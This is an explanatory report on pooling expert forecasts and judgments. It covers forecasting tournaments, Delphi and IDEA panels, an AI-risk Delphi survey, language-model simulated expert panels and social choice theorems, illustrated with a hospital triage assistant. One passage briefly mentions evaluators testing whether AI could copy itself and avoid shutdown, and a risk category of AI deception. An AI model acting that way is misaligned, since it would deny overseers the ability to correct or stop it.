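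On the climate questions, the superforecasters were more accurate than the experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters on both these questions and the four about AI, so their smaller errors on AI may come from a general optimism about technology as well as from special knowledge.

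Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could be due to chance. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts, however, improved on individual accuracy by about one standard deviation, so combining forecasts mattered far more than choosing between the two kinds of forecaster. Even so, the median did no better than a simple extrapolation of the current trend.

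The tournament gives little support to weighting judgments of long-run risks by record. The correlations between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. If accurate and inaccurate forecasters hold much the same views, giving the accurate ones more weight will hardly change the combined figure. A good short-run record may still be useful for judging distant risks, but it can't settle the dispute between people who fear an AI catastrophe and people who don't. It should be more relevant to the triage question, which covers only one year.

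Records can also go out of date, and may not carry over to another subject. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, which tracked forecasts of AI test results from 2021 to 2023. At first, both AI experts and superforecasters expected too little progress. By the second year, the AI experts were better calibrated, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) notes that forecasting skill in one field does not necessarily transfer to another, and that experts are often poor forecasters even in their own. A hospital should therefore trust a judge's recent record on similar systems more than a general reputation for good forecasts.

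### Whose knowledge the seed questions test

In the tournament, a sample of educated members of the public did much worse than the participants, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the participants' median. But the questions were about things like AI test scores and the price of hydrogen, which few people learn about from daily life. The result is weak evidence of how well patients would predict what happens to them after a long wait in an emergency department, so it is a weak reason to give a patients' panel very little weight.

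Seed questions favour developers because they need recorded answers. A developer has thousands of logged test cases, each with a correct ranking, so it is easy to ask how many of 500 chest-pain cases the assistant put in the wrong category. Recorded answers are much harder to find for questions such as how many patients gave up waiting and became seriously ill at home, or how many misunderstood a question because they had no interpreter. Patients may know more about these dangers than anyone else, but their scores would not reflect it.

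Where records exist, they may reflect one party's view. Hospital staff often recorded less harm than patients did for the same events, so organisers who scored judgments against staff reports would penalise patients for disagreeing with staff.

The format also favours some parties. Hanea and Nane warn that people without statistical training often struggle with percentiles, for example by giving the same number for the low and middle values. A patient who understands the danger well could score badly for this reason alone. Practice questions and one-to-one help would reduce the problem, though developers' engineers would probably keep some advantage.

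Neutral seed questions may also fail to detect role bias. A developer's engineers have no reason to slant their answers about salmonella or hospital waiting times, so they can earn a high weight with honest answers and still underestimate the risk of their own product. The hospital could include questions in which each party has a stake. The developer might predict the error rate of its previous product in an independent trial, the hospital's staff might estimate how often they had failed to correct a bad ranking, and the patients' panel might predict how many complaints an outside reviewer would uphold.

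When a subject spans several disciplines, Hanea and Nane recommend a balanced set of seed questions or separate panels for each discipline. For the triage assistant, a third of the questions could cover the software's errors, a third the conditions on the wards and a third what happened to patients afterwards. The balance could greatly change the combined risk. If questions about patients' later health reversed the weights, to 0.1 for the developer and 0.6 for the patients, the combined risk would be 13% instead of 3.5%. The hospital should have all three parties agree on the questions before anyone answers them, because otherwise someone could use the choice of questions to determine the result without the others noticing.

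Separate weights for each danger would avoid some of this. The developer's estimate could count most for how often the software fails, the staff's for how often they would catch the failure, and the patients' for how often people cannot explain their symptoms. The hospital would then calculate the overall risk from those estimates. Separate weights also help guard against underrating a danger that only one party considered, a mistake that a single set of weights would make worse. If the patients' 20% describes such a danger, a weight of 0.1 cuts its contribution to two percentage points, even though nobody has shown that the danger is small.

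Whichever questions it uses, the hospital can hold some back and check whether the performance weights do better than equal weights on those. Colson and Cooke suggest that a study might do better with equal weights if its performance weights fail this test. In the triage example, equal weights would put the risk back at 8%.

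## What do Delphi and other structured panels add?

Weights and pooling rules don't change the estimates being combined. If the patients' 20% reflects a danger that the developer never considered, the developer should hear about it before the hospital combines any numbers. Structured panels allow for this by having people estimate, exchange reasons and estimate again. People can also exchange reasons in an ordinary meeting, but the most senior or talkative person can easily decide the outcome. The Delphi, IDEA and SHELF procedures guard against this in different ways.

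### Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Panel members read the same briefing, and each privately gives an estimate with reasons. A facilitator removes the names and circulates a summary of the estimates, with the main arguments for higher and lower figures. Members then revise their answers, usually over two or three rounds, and the organisers report the median or average of the final round. Because members don't know who gave which answer, a nurse can contradict a professor without embarrassment. But the method is slow, and *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) puts the usual length of a three-round study at three to four months.

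In a faster variant called estimate-talk-estimate, members talk between rounds but can still submit their estimates anonymously. Talking clears up misunderstandings quickly, but the loudest person may gain too much influence, as OTexts' *The Delphi method* points out.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) follows this pattern. Members investigate the question alone and give a private estimate. They discuss everyone's anonymised answers with a facilitator, then privately estimate again, and an analyst combines the second estimates with a formula. For each quantity, they answer four questions:

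1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the truth lies between your lowest and highest values?

A nurse might estimate that the triage assistant will rank between 1% and 10% of gravely ill patients too low, with a best guess of 4% and 70% confidence that the range contains the true figure. The analyst can then widen or narrow everyone's range to the same level of confidence. According to *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, asking for ranges helps to reduce overconfidence, and members never have to agree because a formula combines their answers.

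*Co-designing and building an expert-elicited non-parametric Bayesian network model* describes an IDEA workshop on the spread of an oyster parasite. The organisers split 18 experts into two groups, each as varied as the full panel, because they thought discussion worked best with fewer than ten people. The workshop opened with a debate about whether the seed questions were fair, and the two specialists who had helped write those questions could not take part.

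In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), each expert first privately draws up a probability distribution, which shows how likely they think each possible value is. The group then discusses these distributions and agrees on a single one, as the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) explains in *Dietary reference values for sodium*. The agreed distribution should describe what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after seeing the evidence and hearing the discussion. In *Cumulative dietary risk characterisation of pesticides that have chronic effects*, the facilitator told seven experts that this was not an average of their views or a compromise between them. EFSA recommends a maximum of six to eight experts.

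Groups do not always manage this. During another EFSA assessment, *Cumulative dietary risk assessment of chronic acetylcholinesterase inhibition by residues of pesticides*, three experts each proposed a different distribution, and one expert had found the distribution favoured in the previous round unreasonable. The facilitator then added a distribution that lay between the other four at both extremes, which in practice is hard to distinguish from a compromise.

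| | Delphi | IDEA | SHELF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact between members | Anonymous written summaries | Discussion between two private estimates | Discussion until the group agrees |
| Final result | Median or average of the last round | Formula applied to the second estimates | One distribution accepted by the group |

SHELF could be difficult to use for the triage assistant, because a patients' representative would have to agree on one distribution while sitting with the hospital's managers and the supplier. With IDEA, the patients could listen to the same discussion and still privately answer 20%.

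### Learning or conformity?

There is some evidence that these procedures improve accuracy. In early experiments with Delphi, feedback between rounds made group estimates more accurate. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* cites research showing that Delphi-style forecasts improve when members share information. It also cites early studies in which IDEA did well compared with prediction markets, where people bet on what will happen. In *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, some of IDEA's developers report that it has helped experts predict which research findings other scientists could reproduce.

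Part of the benefit of structured panels comes from averaging. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median forecast was much more accurate than the typical participant's. To measure what discussion adds, researchers have to compare the group's average before and after it. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) attribute the slow uptake of structured procedures in natural resource management to the scarcity of worked examples.

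People's estimates can also converge when nobody has learned anything. In the early Delphi experiments, how much people changed their answers depended both on how far they were from the true answer and on how far they were from the group's median. The effect of the true answer suggests learning, but the effect of the median could be conformity. Suppose the hospital tells the three parties only that their median is 3%, and each party moves halfway towards the median after every round:

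| Round | Developer | Hospital | Patients | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3% | 20% | 8% |
| 2 | 2% | 3% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 3% | 7.25% | 4.25% |

By the third round, the average is below the 5% limit, although nobody has learned anything new about the assistant. If the hospital had circulated the average instead and everyone had moved halfway towards it, the average would have stayed at 8%. So a facilitator can influence the decision just by choosing which summary to send.

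The hospital should keep the first estimates and ask anyone who changes their answer what persuaded them. A developer who goes from 1% to 6% after hearing about failed conversations through an interpreter has learned something. Patients who drop to 5% because the other figures were lower may be deferring to people who know more, which can be sensible, but their estimate then adds little to the others. As another safeguard, the facilitator in *Pain score distribution*, a SHELF study of two elbow operations, calculated the average of the experts' private distributions and kept it hidden, to check whether the discussion was making the group more certain than the experts' own answers justified.

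The spread of first answers is also worth keeping because, in the early experiments, a wider spread went with a larger average error.

### The 272-expert Delphi

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, published in June 2026, covered 24 kinds of AI risk. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries online in three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of them (79%) completed all three. The experts rated the severity only of risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

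Between rounds, the researchers sent the experts charts of the panel's answers, their anonymous comments, and summaries of those comments, some written by AI. The later surveys were pre-filled with each expert's previous answers. This saved time but made keeping an old answer the easiest choice, so an unchanged rating does not show that the expert reconsidered it.

For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity. The scale covered ten areas of harm, including these two:

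| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | No injuries or minor ones | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more |

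A loss of $50 billion does not fit any level. The researchers first set the catastrophic threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a trial with six experts, partly because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year.

Assuming organisations and governments add no new safeguards, the panel's average estimate of the probability of catastrophe within five years was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest estimates were 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, such as deception and weapons design, and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. With "pragmatic" safeguards, five risks remained above 10%, and all 24 were at least 5%. These probabilities should not be added together, because the catastrophes are probably correlated and nobody asked the experts how likely it was that at least one would happen.

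Since these figures are averages, a few very high answers can raise them considerably. Saeri and colleagues report that the median expected severity was around "substantial", but that experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophe was. Fewer than 18 risks might therefore exceed 10% if medians were used. Saeri and colleagues also mention forecasting tournament estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but those were for a far worse catastrophe, with about 800 million deaths.

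The study had no consensus rule for severity, so the finding about 18 risks does not mean the experts agreed. It did have one for their five-point ratings of how vulnerable different parties were to each risk and how responsible they were for dealing with it. Consensus required at least 90% of the experts to be within one point of the median and more than 60% to be exactly on it, although the supplement gives the second figure as 50%.

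By this rule, the panel reached consensus on 81% of the combinations of party and risk with a median of 5 ("extremely vulnerable"), but on only 14% of those with a median of 3 ("moderately vulnerable"). The rule may explain part of the difference, because the median can be 5 only if at least half the panel chose 5, whereas it can be 3 when far fewer chose 3. But the 90% condition is harder to meet at the end of the scale, where the median has only one neighbouring score.

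### Who rated whose exposure

Users and affected stakeholders received median vulnerability ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, but affected stakeholders received only 2 or 3 for responsibility on most of them. General-purpose developers, which build models for many different uses, received 4 or 5 for responsibility and usually 3 or 4 for vulnerability. Governments, regulators and standards bodies also received 4 or 5 for responsibility on most risks.

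Saeri and colleagues think disagreement about vulnerability is largely empirical, because better evidence could show who is exposed to which risks. They think disagreement about responsibility is largely normative. For example, people may disagree about whether a company that supplies computing power should be held responsible for harm that its customers' AI agents cause, even if they agree about how the harm happened.

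This interpretation is reasonable, but the ratings mix facts and values more than it suggests. The study's definition of responsibility combined an actor's obligation, its ability to deal with the risk and its causal influence, and the last two are at least partly factual. One expert argued that users should be more responsible than developers for discrimination, comparing developers to knife makers, who could prevent knife crime only by making blunt knives. Another thought infrastructure providers were highly responsible, because many developers switch on a cloud company's bias detection and trust it. A survey of developers could check the second argument but would not settle the first. Vulnerability included how badly an actor would be harmed, and comparing one person's loss of a job with another's loss of privacy requires a value judgment.

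The ratings of affected people also came from experts rather than from the people affected. To join the panel, experts needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Being refused a loan or misdiagnosed by an AI system did not qualify someone to join. Experts may know better than any one patient how many people a system reaches, but they are less likely to know what happens to those people afterwards. One panellist commented that a bank using a biased system is highly vulnerable, but the person it turns down is extremely vulnerable.

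Self-selection may have affected the panel too. Of the 826 invitations the researchers could track, 163 led to a completed survey, and other experts volunteered through a public form. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried about AI than other experts are. They also note that experts, who rated the severity of risks in their own fields, may be especially worried about those risks. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth when all the experts chose their top three concerns from the full list, but twentieth by severity.

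The results cannot show whether experts who work for developers gave lower estimates than the others, because the supplement lists the types of organisation the experts worked for but not their answers by type. Of the 227 experts counted there, 102 worked at universities and only nine at companies building the most advanced AI. If those nine were spread evenly, between one and five of them would have rated the severity of each risk, too few for a useful comparison.

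That list has no separate category for deployers. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* mentions panellists from financial services and other large companies, which probably use AI, but does not show their views separately. An Australian bank paid for the study and reviewed its design but had no influence on the analysis.

### When discussion does not bring agreement

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Josh Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned participants were all experts in the field, recommended by staff of the project's funder and by members of the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. For eight weeks they read, debated online and by video call, and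 looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds.

At the start, the median concerned participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100. By the end, this had fallen to 20%, while the sceptics' median had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. These changes were small, and some of the movement came from events outside the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

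Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so the disagreement did not come from a failure to listen. Different expectations for the next few years also explained little of it. One of the questions that would do most to narrow the disagreement was whether METR, which evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, learning the answer would reduce the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to only 21.5.

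The groups' forecasts were much closer for the distant future. The concerned participants put the chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within a thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics at 30%. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while concerned participants reasoned from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived. Few events before 2030 could show which starting point is better.

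Rosenberg and colleagues chose these people because they disagreed so strongly, so an ordinary panel might converge more. But even after eight weeks of discussion, any single combined figure depended heavily on the pooling rule. The average of the two final medians is about 10%, while their logarithmic pool is 1.7%.

The groups may agree more about what to do about the risk than about how large it is. One sceptic thought a 1% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance. People with different estimates can still agree on a decision when all of their estimates are above the risk limit.

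### IDEA in models of AI risk

IDEA also helps break a large question into smaller ones. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses it to estimate how much AI would help criminals carry out ransomware attacks, in which they lock a company's files and demand payment. It divides the yearly damage into the number of criminals, the attacks each one attempts, the chance that each step succeeds and the cost of a successful attack. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited accepted.

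The experts estimated each of ten factors for five levels of AI ability, defined by the hardest test task the AI could solve, so each person gave 50 sets of estimates. They then discussed their answers in an online workshop led by superforecasters and estimated everything again. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of criminals, than about probabilities, and more about very capable AI than about weaker systems. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact results for decisions yet.

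*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) explains how to combine such answers. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's estimates, calculates the damage and repeats the process many times. The result is an equal-weight linear pool of the experts' overall risk estimates.

Keeping each expert's answers together when averaging can change the result substantially. Suppose the developer of the triage assistant expects it to misrank 100 gravely ill patients a year and the staff to miss 1% of those mistakes. The hospital expects 10 mistakes a year and thinks the staff will miss 10%. Both therefore expect one missed patient a year. An analyst who averages the two factors separately gets 55 mistakes, of which the staff miss 5.5%, or about three missed patients a year, although neither party expected more than one.

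The same researchers tested whether an expert reviewer would notice bad numbers. They secretly falsified three of twelve probabilities, along with the reasons given for them, and asked a cybersecurity specialist to check all twelve. The specialist objected to all three false ones. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer in one field.

### Panels of language models

Completing one such risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work, and few people know both AI and the relevant danger well. For these reasons, participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested using language models to replace or supplement human experts. Murray and colleagues had already tried this by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 the backgrounds of five invented cybersecurity experts. Its probability estimates were close to the human panel's, but its estimates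 of quantities were often much lower. Its estimates were also less uncertain than the humans', especially about very capable AI.

Lorenz and Fritz automated the whole Delphi procedure, with five simulated experts and a simulated facilitator. They first tested single-round panels on questions with known answers. The panels predicted how often an AI agent had succeeded at a set of cybersecurity tasks, given the results of other agents. Panels using GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, two models from 2025, were wrong by about 4 to 6 percentage points on average. Guessing the other agents' average success rate gave errors of 12 to 20 points. But the simulated experts' ranges contained the right answer only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the set of tasks.

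They then repeated an earlier study in which two human panels had estimated the chance that criminals with AI help would succeed in writing malware. GPT-5.1 differed from one panel by 5.0 points on average and Claude Opus 4.1 by 12.8, while the two panels differed from each other by 16.6. GPT-5.1 must therefore have differed from the other panel by at least 11.6 points on average. Close agreement with one group of experts is weak evidence of accuracy when another group gives such different answers.

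Agreement was poorer on questions about the distant future. In a repeat of a 2019 study on melting ice sheets, both models' median estimates of sea-level rise by 2050 under strong warming were about 65 millimetres, compared with 120 for the human experts. For 2300, one model's median was 2.6 times the other's.

Simulated panels can help find badly worded questions. In a repeat of the ransomware study, the models gave surprisingly low figures for the ransom that victims pay. The briefing said that 30% of victims paid and that those who did paid $550,000. The models' written reasoning showed that most of the simulated experts had multiplied the two numbers, although the question concerned only victims who paid. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers were within 6% of the human median. A hospital could test its own questions this way before putting them to staff and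 patients.

Panels of simulated experts are much less varied than they look. In the ransomware study, answers from simulated experts running on the same model differed by 2.4 points in the first round and by 0.5 points after the simulated facilitator summarised them. Answers from the same simulated expert on two different models differed by 4.8 points at first and by 4.4 afterwards. Five simulated experts on one model are therefore closer to one judge than to five, and they cannot contribute a real patient's experience. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty from the first-round spread and from the differences between models.

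The human experts in that study also moved towards their panel's average. The spread of their answers fell by about a quarter between rounds, but they rarely gave the average as a reason for changing their answers. A hospital that looks for conformity only in its panel's written reasons could easily miss it.

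## What if the parties disagree about values as well as facts?

Even if the developer, the hospital and the patients come to agree that the triage assistant has a 4% chance of seriously injuring someone in a year, they may still disagree about whether shorter queues justify that risk, or about which danger to deal with first. Pooling rules only combine probabilities, so they cannot settle either question. Social choice theory studies rules that turn individual preferences or judgments into a collective one. Its best-known results are impossibility theorems, which show that no rule can meet a few reasonable conditions all at once.

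### Arrow's theorem

The hospital has enough money to fix one fault before it switches the assistant on. The parties rank three faults by how urgently they want each one fixed:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Data leaks | Missed infections | Language errors |
| Hospital | Missed infections | Language errors | Data leaks |
| Patients | Language errors | Data leaks | Missed infections |

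Two of the three parties put data leaks above missed infections, two put missed infections above language errors, and two put language errors above data leaks. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, although each party's own ranking is consistent. If the hospital holds a vote between two faults and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides which fault wins. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

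In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out his conditions for a good rule, which in plain words are:

1. It works for any combination of individual rankings.
2. It always produces a ranking, possibly with ties but never with a circle.
3. If everyone ranks one option above another, so does the group.
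4. The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.
5. Nobody is a dictator, whose preferences the group always follows whatever the others want.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are more than two options. Voting on pairs meets the last three, but with rankings like those in the table it produces a circle. Methods that give points for each place in a ranking avoid circles but break the fourth condition.

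One way out is to limit the first condition. Suppose the parties must decide how much the assistant may do on its own, and the options, from least to most automation, are: nothing, advise nurses, or rank patients without a check. If each party has a favourite and likes the other options less the further they are from it, majority voting among an odd number of people never produces a cycle, and the middle person's favourite wins. The encyclopedia cites evidence that discussion sometimes brings people's preferences closer to this pattern. But data leaks, missed infections and language errors are different kinds of harm with no natural order, so discussion may not help much there.

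Another way to avoid Arrow's theorem is to collect more information than rankings. A ranking doesn't show whether the patients think language errors are slightly worse than data leaks or ten times worse. Arrow left out such differences because he saw no sense in adding one person's satisfaction to another's. The economist Amartya Sen later showed that measuring the strength of each person's preferences isn't enough to avoid the theorem, because the strengths also have to be comparable between people.

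A less demanding method is for each party to grade each fault as minor, serious or critical, and for the hospital to rank the faults by their median grades. With an odd number of judges, this rule meets versions of all five conditions adapted to grades, and Arrow acknowledged late in life that his theorem had left out the possibility of grading. The method works only if "serious" means much the same to everyone. If people may have very different thresholds for the same grade, a theorem closely related to Arrow's applies. Patients and hospital staff often graded the harm from the same incidents differently, and even nurses agreed only weakly with one another, so a hospital would have to define its grades carefully before relying on them.

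### The discursive dilemma

A hospital often has to answer several connected questions, and majority answers to them can contradict one another. Suppose the rule is to withhold a system if failure is likely and the harm would be serious. The three parties judge it like this:

| | Is failure likely? | Would the harm be serious? | Withhold the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
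| Deployer | Yes | No | No |
| Users' representative | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of the three parties think failure is likely, and two think the harm would be serious. All three agree that the system should be withheld if both are true, yet two of them would release it. Legal scholars had noticed the same problem in courts, where a majority of judges may find that a contract was valid and a majority may find that the defendant broke it, but a majority may also find that the defendant isn't liable.

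List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma and prove that many other rules share the problem. They show that no rule can meet all of their conditions. The rule must handle any combination of judgments that are individually rational, count everyone's judgments equally, and treat every question in the same way. The group's answers must also be complete, contain no contradictions and include whatever follows from them logically.

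The table shows why. If people and questions count equally, only the number of supporters matters. "Failure is likely", "the harm would be serious" and "release the system" each have two supporters, so the group must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting them all breaks the rule for withholding. Rejecting them all means withholding a system that the group considers neither likely to fail nor seriously harmful.

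The most practical remedy is to vote only on the premises and derive the conclusion from the results. In the example, the group would withhold the system. This method gives up equal treatment of the questions, since the parties' votes on the conclusion no longer count. It can also overrule everybody. List and Pettit describe three workers who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They will do so only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice, but each condition still passes by two votes to one, and voting on the premises commits them to it.

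People may also disagree about which questions are the premises. One person may first judge how likely and how serious a failure is, then decide whether to release the system. Another may be confident that similar systems have been safe enough to release, and conclude that failure can't be both likely and serious. List and Pettit see no neutral test for choosing between these approaches. Voting on premises can also tempt people to vote dishonestly. The deployer, which wants the system released, could get its way by claiming that failure is unlikely.

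A group can instead give one person the authority to settle contradictions, but then its members no longer count equally. Or it can hope that its members' views converge. Suppose an odd number of members can be lined up so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side and those who say no are all on the other. The majority will then always agree with the person in the middle, so its answers will be consistent. The three parties in the table can't be lined up this way.

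### Combining beliefs and values

The discursive dilemma involves yes-or-no judgments. Using probabilities and numerical values avoids it but creates another problem. Suppose a hospital is considering an AI tool that may lead to staff cuts. The hospital's managers gain 1 if it does and lose 1 if it doesn't, and they think cuts are 80% likely. The nurses have the opposite values and think cuts are only 20% likely. The tool costs each side 0.1, so their expected gains are:

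managers: 0.8 × 1 - 0.2 × 1 - 0.1 = 0.5

nurses: 0.8 × 1 - 0.2 × 1 - 0.1 = 0.5

The managers put the chance of cuts at 0.8, and the nurses put it at 0.2. Both sides favour the tool. But if they average their beliefs and put the chance at 0.5, the possible gain and loss cancel out and each side expects to lose 0.1, so both would reject the tool.

Other weights solve the problem only in part. Let *b* be the managers' share of the weight on beliefs and *v* their share of the weight on values, with the rest going to the nurses. The group's expected gain is

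0.6 × (2*b* - 1) × (2*v* - 1) - cost

If both shares are 75%, this comes to 0.05 at a cost of 0.1, and the group buys the tool. At a cost of 0.2 it comes to -0.05, and the group refuses, although each side would want the tool at any cost below 0.6. A group that always respects their agreement must also buy it at any cost below 0.6. This requires *b* and *v* to be both 1 or both 0, which means that either the managers or the nurses decide everything.

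Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, proved that a group whose beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs, and whose values depend only on its members' values, can meet two conditions only by adopting one member's beliefs. The first condition is that the group adopts any belief all its members share. The second is that it never chooses an option when every member, given their own beliefs and values, prefers another.

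Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, reached a similar conclusion using a standard theory of rational choice, in which people weigh the value of each outcome by how likely they think it is. If the group must follow that theory and respect every unanimous strict preference, it has to copy some member's beliefs or values. If it must also respect unanimous indifference, and side with those who have a preference when everyone else is indifferent, no rule can meet all the requirements. Both results depend on technical conditions, roughly that the members' beliefs and values differ in enough independent ways. If everyone has the same beliefs, the group can adopt them and combine the values.

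### Spurious unanimity

The managers and the nurses agree about the tool because their disagreement about facts offsets their disagreement about values. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls this kind of agreement spurious. In his example, a poor country is considering a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some of its people expect the bridge to end their traditional way of life and welcome that. The rest love that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little more convenience. An organisation that pays for the bridge because everyone wants it cannot say which group's reasons justify it, because accepting one group's reasons means rejecting the other's.

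Mongin shows that, under the standard theory, if two people have different beliefs and rank two outcomes in opposite ways, there are always choices on which they agree for opposite reasons. The result doesn't show how often hospitals face such choices. But a deployer and its staff may well disagree about both what a system will do and what they want it to do, and a survey that measures only their support for the system would miss this.

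The workers who all opposed giving up their pay rise also did so for different reasons. Mongin (2008) connects the problem to judgments of that kind. He replaced the condition about treating each question separately with a weaker one that he considered defensible, but found that still only a dictatorship could meet all the conditions. He therefore blamed the requirement to respect unanimity. On this view, overruling the workers' unanimous opposition is less objectionable than it looks.

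*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) keeps a limited form of the unanimity condition. Its example is two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each gains 1 if he wins, loses 5 if he dies and gets 0 if there is no duel, so he will fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above five in six. The two men cannot both be right. Gilboa and colleagues argue only that the men's agreement is no reason to approve of the duel, not that society should forbid it.

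Gilboa and colleagues require the group to be indifferent between two options only when everyone is indifferent between them and agrees on the probability of every outcome. This weaker requirement no longer forces the group to copy one person. They prove that the group's values must then be a weighted sum of its members' values, and its beliefs a weighted average of its members' beliefs. They need further conditions to guarantee that nobody gets a zero or negative weight. With equal weights, the managers and the nurses would, as a group, reject the tool. The condition doesn't require the group to follow their agreement, because that agreement depends on different forecasts of staff cuts.

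The condition leaves out some agreements that seem sound. Suppose the managers think there is a 60% chance that a tool will shorten queues, the nurses think the chance is 80%, and both would want it at either figure. Their agreement doesn't depend on the difference in their probabilities. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose counting unanimity whenever a single belief, if everyone held it, would justify everyone's preference. This would count the agreement about queues but not the one about staff cuts, because the managers want the tool only if the chance of cuts is above 55% and the nurses only if it is below 45%. They argue that people with incompatible beliefs can't all be right, whereas tastes can't be mistaken.

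Even agreement about probabilities can mislead. Mongin imagines an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Suppose 10% are white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An observer then asks each of them how likely it is that they drew an even number of white balls in total. Someone who drew white will say 10%, the chance that the other person also drew white, and someone who drew black will say 90%. If both say 10%, the observer can work out that both drew white. The total is therefore two, an even number, although both people thought an even total very unlikely.

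The two answers average 10%, so a group that follows its members' shared belief would be badly wrong. Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, point out this weakness in the 2004 condition, since people may agree about a probability only because each lacks the other's information. Feedback between rounds of a panel would solve the problem here, because each person would hear that the other had also said 10% and realise that both balls were white.

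### Separating facts from values

Pivato and Tchouante argue that finding the right group beliefs is a problem about knowledge, finding the right group values is one about ethics, and there is no reason for one theorem to solve both. They therefore use a separate unanimity condition for each. The condition for values applies to choices that depend on events to which people with very different beliefs assign almost the same probabilities, such as where a roulette wheel stops. It makes the group's values a weighted sum of its members' values, without restricting the group's beliefs. The condition for beliefs applies to choices with only two possible outcomes, where everyone agrees which outcome is better. It keeps the group's beliefs within the range of its members' beliefs, without restricting the group's values.

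This separation lets the group choose a pooling rule that suits its evidence. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) shows that a group can be fully rational, even as it learns new facts, if it adds up its members' values but combines their beliefs geometrically, much as the logarithmic pool does.

For the triage assistant, a hospital could first have a panel estimate how often the software will cause each kind of injury. The parties would then decide separately how bad each injury is and how much risk the shorter queues are worth. The hospital would get a consistent decision, and it could check the estimates against later results without reopening the argument about values. But it would have to give up the idea that a choice everyone supports must be right. In the staffing example, it would deny the tool to managers and nurses who both want it, because of a 50% forecast that neither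 side believes. It would also have to assume that the managers' gain of 1 equals the nurses' loss of 1, a kind of comparison Arrow thought meaningless.

A deeper objection is that facts and values don't separate cleanly. Mongin reports a criticism, which he finds powerful, that the "consequences" people value are never final. The nurses may give staff cuts a value of -1 because they forecast longer waits and more mistakes. If the panel found that cuts would not affect care, the nurses might change the -1 to -0.3. The hospital could ask them to value waits and mistakes instead, but long waits are bad partly because of what they may lead to, and there is no obvious place to stop.

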